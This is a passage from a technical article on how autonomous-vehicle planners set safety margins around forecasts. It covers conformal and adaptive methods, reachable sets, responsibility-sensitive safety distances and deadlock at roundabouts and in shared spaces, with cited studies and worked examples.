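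Adding a few roundabouts to the calibration data wouldn't necessarily help, because the guarantee applies only to all cases taken together. If roundabouts make up 5% of the cases, a radius that covers 95% of the highway cases and none of the roundabout cases still covers about 90% overall. A separate radius for each kind of road would be safer, but each would need its own calibration recordings.

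### Margins that adapt

Adaptive versions enlarge the radius after a miss and shrink it while the forecasts are good. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods guarantee coverage only on average over time. A car could meet a 90% target over a ten-minute drive and still have margins that are too small for one full minute, which might be the minute it spends at a roundabout. Adaptation also comes late, because the error of a three-second forecast is known only after three seconds. By then, a car at 8 m/s has driven about a quarter of the way round a circle with a 15 m radius.

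Rahaman and colleagues instead try to choose the right radius in advance:

1. The car measures something about the current traffic, such as its density.
2. A diffusion model generates typical forecasting errors for traffic of that kind, and the car calculates a radius $C$ from them.
3. The car adds a further margin $\Delta(r)$, where $r$ limits how far the generated errors may differ from the real ones:

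$$C^{\text{rob}}=C+\Delta(r).$$

The test used a simulated car and two other road users in a two-lane corridor. The larger radius met its 90% target across ten versions of the traffic, each further from the original than the last. With a fixed radius, the car often collided if it planned only once, at the start. Replanning at every step prevented many of these collisions even when the radius was too small, so frequent replanning offers some protection by itself.

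The method still needs a value for $r$, which Rahaman and colleagues estimate from a few recordings of the new conditions or from earlier recordings of similar ones. Half of their ten versions had supplied training data for the diffusion model, and the others were similar to these. A company with only highway recordings would have nothing comparable for a roundabout. Generating the errors is also slow, taking up to half a second per step, while the planners in the nuPlan tests had a tenth of a second.

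Shared space creates another difficulty, because the margin changes what people do. A car that keeps a wider margin slows down earlier, so more pedestrians keep walking, and the errors recorded with the old driving style no longer apply. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the car doesn't influence others. Binny and Dixit drop this assumption and repeat the calibration. They run the car with the current margin, record how others respond, calculate a new margin, and continue until it stops changing. They prove that the margin converges if a small change in it causes a small enough change in behaviour.

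In simulations with two or three road users, this improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. But the simulated road users planned much like the car, and nobody has shown that the margin would stabilize in a street full of people.

### Everything another road user could do

Worst-case methods plan for everything other road users could do within stated limits, however unlikely, so they don't need probabilities. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes the usual steps. The software calculates all the space another car could occupy (its reachable set), removes the parts the car could reach only by breaking traffic rules, and plans a path around the rest.

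Instead of forecasting one path, a planner can compute the set of all positions each road user could reach under assumed limits on speed, acceleration and rule-breaking. If those limits hold and the car has detected everyone, a path outside these sets can't end in a collision. *SanDRA* (2025) uses such sets to check driving decisions made by a large language model, and its guarantee covers only behaviour that fits the assumed traffic rules and models. A set restricted to legal behaviour would have excluded the path of the speeding car in Cruise's 2022 collision.

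The models of movement can be wrong too. In *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019), the calculated sets contained the vehicle's true path in 92% to 99% of the time steps in replayed runs, so they did not cover every possible movement.

Wider limits make the guarantee stronger but leave less room to drive. Someone standing still who might run at 3 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within 9 m after three seconds. *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses narrower reachable sets that depend on direction and recalculates them at every update. *Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR* (2025) lists memory and computing time in complex scenes among the remaining problems.

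### Responsibility-sensitive safety

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue that driving becomes impossible if a driver has to allow for the extreme worst case. They instead propose responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which assumes only the worst behaviour that is still reasonable. RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes a collision, though it may still be in collisions that others cause.

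For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b}-\frac{v_f^2}{2B}\right]_+ ,$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces a negative result with zero. The rear car drives at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers during its response time $\rho$, in which it may still be accelerating at up to $a$. The third is its braking distance at a comfortable rate $b$. The last is the braking distance of the front car, which brakes as hard as the model allows, at $B$.

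Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes example values of $\rho=0.3$ s, $a=2$, $b=4$ and $B=8$ m/s². If both cars are driving at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), then

$$d_{\min}=4.2+0.1+26.2-12.1\approx18.4\text{ m}.$$

The following distance is safe as long as the front car doesn't brake harder than 8 m/s² or reverse, so the rear car doesn't have to forecast whether the front car will brake. If the front car could brake at 10 m/s², the distance would have to be 20.9 m, and if it could stop instantly, 30.5 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these values.

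A planner can still use forecasts to drive smoothly, while RSS makes the car brake if the distance becomes too short. A bad forecast then makes the ride less comfortable but not less safe, as long as the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof of the rules for cars in the same lane and tests the resulting code in simulation. The proof can't show that real drivers stay within the assumed limits. Hasuo considers zero accidents unrealistic for that reason, and because a car with traffic on all sides can't escape if another driver steers into it.

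### Stuck at the entry

These assumptions can determine whether a planner ever lets a car enter a roundabout. Suppose the car pulls out from a standstill at 2 m/s² in front of another circulating at 8 m/s. In the broad worst case, the other driver accelerates just as hard, so the gap shrinks by 8 m every second. A planner that looks four seconds ahead needs a gap of at least 32 m, and one that looks six seconds ahead needs 48 m, about half the circumference of a circle with a 15 m radius. If a car passes every four seconds, neither gap ever appears. Adding a limit on cornering speed would help, because no car could reach 16 m/s on such a tight circle, as the worst case assumes it does after four seconds.

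RSS requires a much smaller gap because it assumes the circulating driver will brake if necessary. Circulating traffic has priority, but a car may still merge if the driver behind can stop in time. If the entering car is treated as stationary, Hasuo's values give a stopping distance of just under 12 m. Those values include a response time of 0.3 seconds, which is fast for a person. If the driver takes a full second to respond, the distance is 21.5 m.

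RSS doesn't solve the problem of the unknown exit either. When another car's route is unclear, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require a check of every possible route, so the waiting car may have to keep waiting for cars that are about to leave the roundabout. Priority can also be unclear, and *A Rule-Compliance Path Planner for Lane-Merge Scenarios Based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2024) extends RSS to handle this at lane merges.

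In shared space, nobody has fixed priority. For residential streets, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give pedestrians priority and assume that they respond within half a second and then slow down at 2 m/s². A car must then stay 0.5 m away from someone standing still and leave 2.4 m ahead of someone walking at 1.4 m/s. These distances are practical, but a child chasing a ball might not stop in time. The 9 m circle for someone who might start running covers that case, but a few such circles would leave cars no way through the street.

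Lindemann and colleagues call this deadlock the robot freezing problem, and large enough conformal margins can cause it too. Human drivers get through a crowd by edging forward until someone lets them pass, but a planner that assumes the worst of everyone can't rely on that cooperation. PDM-Closed often stalled in unfamiliar cities even though it doesn't assume the worst.

An overly cautious driving system can still be unsafe. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of a Michigan test track. When merging into a roundabout with circulating traffic, Autoware collided in 8 of 120 runs and drove more cautiously than normal in most of the others. When pedestrians used a crosswalk, it never collided but usually waited several seconds after they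 had crossed. When they crossed elsewhere, it collided in 79% of runs. The tests didn't isolate the effects of forecasting or any of these safeguards. Autoware also stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, which its developers fixed after Liu and colleagues reported the fault.
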